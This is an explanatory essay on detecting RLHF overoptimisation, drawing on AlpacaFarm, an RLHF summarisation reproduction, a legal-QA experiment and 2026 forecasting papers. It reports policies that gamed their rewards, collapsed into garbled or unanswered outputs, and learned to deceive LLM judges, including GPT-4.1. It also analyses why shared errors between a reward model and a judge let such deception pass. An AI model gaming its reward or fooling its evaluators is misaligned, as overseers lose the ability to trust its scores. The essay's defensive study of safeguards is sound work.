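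GPT-4's greater consistency may explain this. Its verdicts differed from the majority of three of its own verdicts only 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people. *AlpacaFarm* suggests that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which leaves the policy more errors to exploit. In support of this, flipping labels at random seemed to cause some overoptimisation even without the pool of annotators. Agreement with people doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-4 matched the majority of three people about 65% of the time, and another person matched it 66% of the time.

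If that explanation is right, the GPT-4 experiment may have contained little overoptimisation of GPT-4's own preferences. People might still have seen a decline in those policies, but neither the human curve nor the GPT-4 check could show whether they would have. The human curve came from people judging policies trained on human labels. The GPT-4 check could miss a decline that people would see, because training on GPT-4's preferences moves a policy toward outputs that GPT-4 rates highly, even where people would rate them differently.

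Even the pool of annotators was unreliable at measuring how far one model led another. People preferred ChatGPT's answers to Davinci003's 52.9% of the time and the fine-tuned starting model's answers to Davinci003's 44.3% of the time, a gap of 8.6 points. The pool's figures were 61.4% and 36.7%, a gap of 24.7 points. If the pool had made errors at the same rates for both models, the gap could only have shrunk, so its accuracy must have differed between them, unless chance played a large part. The pool still ranked the methods in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

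### A collapse that GPT-3.5 caught

Hugging Face researchers and their collaborators later reproduced OpenAI's summarisation project in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds at each size. GPT-3.5 then compared each final checkpoint's summaries with summaries written by people. It chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries nearly 80% of the time, but chose those from two of the 1-billion-parameter runs less than 20% of the time.

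Those two runs looked successful on the reward chart because their penalised reward was higher, even though their KL divergences were around 50 and 85 nats. With the project's penalty coefficient of 0.05, those divergences subtracted about 2.5 and 4.25 points, so the unpenalised score must have risen by more than that. The size of the divergences was itself a reason for suspicion. Summaries could be at most 53 tokens long, so 85 nats is at least 1.6 nats per token, which makes a typical token about five times as likely under the policy as under the starting model.

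When the researchers read some of the summaries, they found words run together without spaces, so the low win rate reflected a real failure, not just the judge's bias against a new style.

A sample of 30 prompts would have been enough to detect a long-run win rate of 20%. A policy with that win rate has about a 94% chance of scoring significantly below 50%. It wins about 6 of the 30 comparisons, which gives a Wilson interval of 9% to 37%. A policy that wins 24 of 30 has an interval of 63% to 90%.

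50% may be the wrong baseline because the opponents were human-written summaries, which would often beat a small starting model. If the starting model won a third of the time, detecting a fall to 20% would take about 95 prompts, even if the developer knew the starting rate exactly. A developer can tell from a few dozen prompts that a policy is very bad, but may need more to tell whether RLHF made it worse.

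The researchers used GPT-3.5 to judge only the final checkpoints, so they found the problem after training had finished. Each run trained on a million summaries in batches of 512, or about 1,950 updates. Checking 30 prompts every 100 updates would have taken fewer than 600 comparisons and cost less than $6 at Lambert's price for model labels.

There was also a sign of trouble before RLHF began, when the researchers compared the reward models' preferences with GPT-3.5's on the same pairs of summaries. The two agreed on about 40% of pairs at 1 billion parameters, 73% at 2.8 billion and 77% at 6.9 billion. Agreement of 40% is worse than chance, although the smallest reward models matched human labels about 63% of the time. Fewer than 20 pairs would usually be enough to tell 40% agreement from 73%. The low agreement would have been a reason to watch these runs closely, but it couldn't predict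 which seeds would fail, since only two of the four failed badly.

GPT-3.5's verdicts also produced what was nearly a false alarm. When the researchers tried reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each batch, the resulting policies had lower win rates and wrote shorter summaries. Among summaries of similar length, the policies trained with and without whitening performed about equally well. A developer who saw only the overall win rate might have rejected whitening for lowering quality, when it had mainly changed length.

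### A judge that caught some policies and missed others

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, with a language model's scores treated as ground truth. This gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons at length before answering. The researchers used its scores, from 0 to 9, to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family. The smaller judges supplied the reward for three policies with 4 billion to 8 billion parameters, trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored checkpoints on 1,000 held-out prompts.

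Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. Most policies trained on judges that didn't reason eventually received the maximum score from the judge that trained them, while the gold judge's scores rose and then fell. A larger training judge raised the peak and delayed the decline, but even a 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the decline, and neither did adding a KL penalty.

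Policies trained on the reasoning judges received high scores from both the training judge and the gold judge. But when the researchers read more than 100 answers from one policy, they found that it had learned to deceive the judge without doing what the user asked.

The deception also worked on another judge, GPT-4.1, in Arena-Hard, a benchmark where a language model compares answers with those of a fixed opponent. This policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.6% on creative writing against Gemini 2.0 Flash, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and OpenAI's o4-mini at 79.8%. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on a set of hard prompts.

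More prompts wouldn't have helped, because they would only have given a better estimate of how often the judge fell for the answers.

Two features of these results could still have alerted a developer. The gold judge's scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. The results also implied that a small model first released in 2024 had overtaken much larger and newer ones at creative writing, which is hard to believe. Developers usually set alarms for falling win rates, but a sudden large rise also deserves investigation.

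The training judges' agreement with the gold judge was a poor predictor of how training would turn out. The table reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. "Distilled" judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. The other reasoning judges learned only from whether their scores matched the gold judge's.

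| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' results under the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Scores fell |
| No reasoning, 14B, with written criteria | 89.7 | Scores fell |
| Reasoning, 4B, not distilled | 85.1 | Poor |
| Reasoning, 8B, not distilled | 86.0 | Poor |
| Reasoning, 4B, distilled | 85.9 | High scores |
| Reasoning, 8B, distilled | 89.3 | High scores |

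The judge with the highest agreement led to policies that the gold judge scored poorly. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed by less than one point in agreement, but only the distilled one led to policies that the gold judge scored highly.

### A check against known answers

A judge can't deceive anyone about a question with a known answer if a program does the marking. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a deliberately bad reward, which paid for citations, legal jargon and length. The reward ignored whether the answer was right. At three early checkpoints, the researchers tested the policy on 84 held-out questions:

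| Training step | Proxy reward | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 42 of 84 | 50% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 37 of 84 | 44% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 28 of 84 | 33% |

These numbers are only moderate evidence of a decline. If the checkpoints are treated as independent samples, the first two don't differ significantly (p = 0.44). The first and last do (p = 0.03), but not after a Bonferroni correction for the three possible comparisons, which requires p below 0.017. With a sample of 84, an unpaired test has only about a 59% chance of detecting a true fall from 50% to 33%.

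Pairing the questions could make the evidence much stronger or somewhat weaker. If 14 questions went from right to wrong and none went the other way, p would be about 0.0001. If as many questions as possible had changed in both directions, p would be about 0.09. McNemar's test is significant if no more than 50 of the 84 questions changed, but we can't tell from the accuracies alone how many did.

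Sahoo and Shenk confirmed the decline by testing the policy on 320 other questions after 476 steps. Accuracy had fallen from 50% before training to 7.2%. The model got 141 questions right before training and wrong afterwards, and only 4 changed in the other direction. The KL divergence at step 45 was still below 0.01, so someone watching only that number would have had no reason to stop training.

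Most of the fall came from missing answers. The model was supposed to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%. The reward favored responses longer than the 256-token limit allowed, so the policy wrote up to the limit. It may have learned to avoid giving an answer, or the limit may have cut off the last line. On the roughly 35 questions it did answer, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training, but the interval around the 66% runs from 49% to 79%.

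This run measured accuracy rather than a judge's preference, so it doesn't show how a judged win rate would have changed. A judge told to look for a final answer would probably have detected the decline, but one that favours length and an authoritative tone might have preferred the later checkpoints. The run also used one seed and a hand-written formula instead of a learned reward model, so it demonstrates the value of known answers more than it represents typical RLHF.

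Sahoo and Shenk had designed another score to detect this kind of reward hacking from citations, jargon and length, but length dominated it. As accuracy fell over the three checkpoints, the score rose from 0.89 to 0.94, and by the end almost every answer scored close to the maximum of 1, whether right or wrong. The researchers could have learned almost as much from a chart of answer length.

### Errors that the reward model and the judge share

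RLHF training can make a judge worse at recognising bad answers, and the risk is greatest when the judge and the reward model make the same mistakes. If the policy learns to exploit those mistakes, the judge also wrongly prefers its answers, so the win rate can rise while quality falls.

This explanation fits the published runs. The 1-billion-parameter reward models in the summarisation project were trained on human labels and disagreed with GPT-3.5 on most pairs, so there was little reason to expect a policy that exploited one of them to do well with GPT-3.5 too. In *AlpacaFarm*'s single-prompt experiment, the reward model was trained on labels from the same GPT-4 annotator that later judged the outputs. In the legal experiment, the marking program had nothing in common with the reward.

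The results of Liu and colleagues are the most informative because the same gold judge caught some policies and missed others. It missed those whose training judges had been trained to imitate its reasoning. The researchers conclude that access to this reasoning makes a training judge more effective, which is true if the goal is high scores from the gold judge. But the training judges probably also learned the gold judge's weaknesses, so a policy that found a way to exploit one could also exploit the other. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, and these training judges may also have been harder to exploit in simpler ways, leaving only methods that worked on stronger judges.

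### Testing the usual safeguards

**A judge from another model family** can still share the training judge's errors if one has learned from the other's judgments. In the Liu experiments, the training judges were Qwen models and the gold judge came from OpenAI, but they probably shared errors because one had learned from the other. GPT-4.1 was a different model from the gold judge, with different instructions and prompts, but it also came from OpenAI. Its failure shows that changing the model isn't always enough, but it doesn't show how a judge from an unrelated developer would have done.

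The transfer to GPT-4.1 was also uneven. The other two policies, trained from Qwen models, did worse on Arena-Hard than the Llama policy, so a second judge may catch some deceptive policies.

Liu and colleagues also tried rewriting the gold judge's instructions, which already warned against manipulative answers because of earlier tests. They added rules aimed at the specific behaviour, but after several attempts the judge still failed to detect it. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer judges may be harder to deceive, but they will have different weaknesses that policies trained against them can exploit.

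Human spot checks would have worked well against a policy that deceives the judge on nearly every prompt. If people reviewed ten random comparisons that the judge awarded to the policy and disagreed with the judge on all ten, the upper bound of the Wilson interval for the share of deserved wins would be 28%. Ten comparisons cost $3 at *AlpacaFarm*'s price.

People are less reliable when they share the judge's bias. In *AlpacaFarm*, the PPO policy won 55% of human comparisons with Davinci003, and ChatGPT won 53%. The researchers were surprised that a 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than ChatGPT. They had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and both the crowdworkers and the simulated annotators preferred longer answers. Under a similar set of simulated annotators, ChatGPT without the limit won 89% of comparisons and the PPO policy won 44%.

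Reading the answers exposed the failure in both the summarisation runs and the Liu experiments. It works better when the fault is common and obvious. If every answer has the fault, reading one is enough. If 5% do, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 50 has a 92% chance. The sample should come from the whole evaluation set, including wins, because a judge fooled by bad answers will record them as wins.

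Reading a sample of answers works poorly when a fault takes expertise or research to recognise. In the legal experiment, a program extracted 12 case names from the trained model's answers, and all 12 passed a test for plausible form. One resembled the name of a landmark Supreme Court case without matching it. Readers would have had to look the cases up in a database to find out which existed, and few would do that during a training run.

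Adding questions with known answers protects against a judge's errors because these questions can be scored without a judge. If a policy no longer does what users ask on any kind of prompt, even a small set of these questions should reveal it. For example, a fall in accuracy from 50% to 7% shows up clearly on 30 questions.

The protection covers only what those questions measure. A policy's advice could become padded or flattering while its accuracy on mathematics problems stayed level. The policy could also learn to deceive only on prompts without a checkable answer, where deception is more likely to earn reward.

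All four safeguards would have been easy to add to these runs. Reading 20 answers takes a few minutes and needs no new software, so there is little reason to skip it.

### Predicting when and how a policy will exploit its reward

Two 2026 papers try to forecast reward hacking before training starts. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts the first training step at which at least half of a policy's sampled answers are reward hacks. Its simulator learned from ten coding runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and then predicted the outcome of eight training plans for a 4-billion-parameter one. Its estimates of the median step were off by 11% on average, compared with 24% for estimates based on five real runs of each plan. The real runs gave worse estimates because hacking began at quite different times in runs that differed only in their seed.

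A forecast like this could help a developer decide when to check. If it puts the change near step 400, checking often from step 300 makes more sense than checking at even intervals. But Deng and colleagues studied only coding tasks with automatic tests and kinds of cheating that a program could detect. Their method needs examples that someone has already recognised as cheating, so it can't forecast a kind of cheating that nobody has noticed.

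In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predict which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit first. They multiply the rate at which the policy's answers trigger a flaw by the rate at which the judge accepts those answers, because a flaw can affect training only when both happen. Suppose 1% of the policy's answers trigger one flaw and the judge accepts 30% of them, while 0.1% trigger another and the judge accepts 90%. The first flaw earns reward on 0.3% of answers and the second on 0.09%, so the policy should exploit the first sooner, even though the judge catches it more often.

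Policies exploited the judge in 12 of 36 main training runs across seven judges. In all 12, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest product, while the flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6. A judge's general accuracy was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 98% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a related judge with 93% accuracy in only one of three.

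Lyu and colleagues trained a small policy on mathematics problems, after first teaching it to produce the relevant kinds of answer. Without that preparation, it produced them so rarely that no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. Their judges also compared answers with a known solution, which is easier to do reliably than judging helpfulness or style.

The same audit could include the evaluation judge. Before training, a developer can collect answers that the reward model overrates and count how many the judge also prefers to a good reference answer. The win rate should fall if the policy learns to write the kind of answers the judge rejects, but it will miss the kind the judge also overrates, so the developer can look for those by other means.
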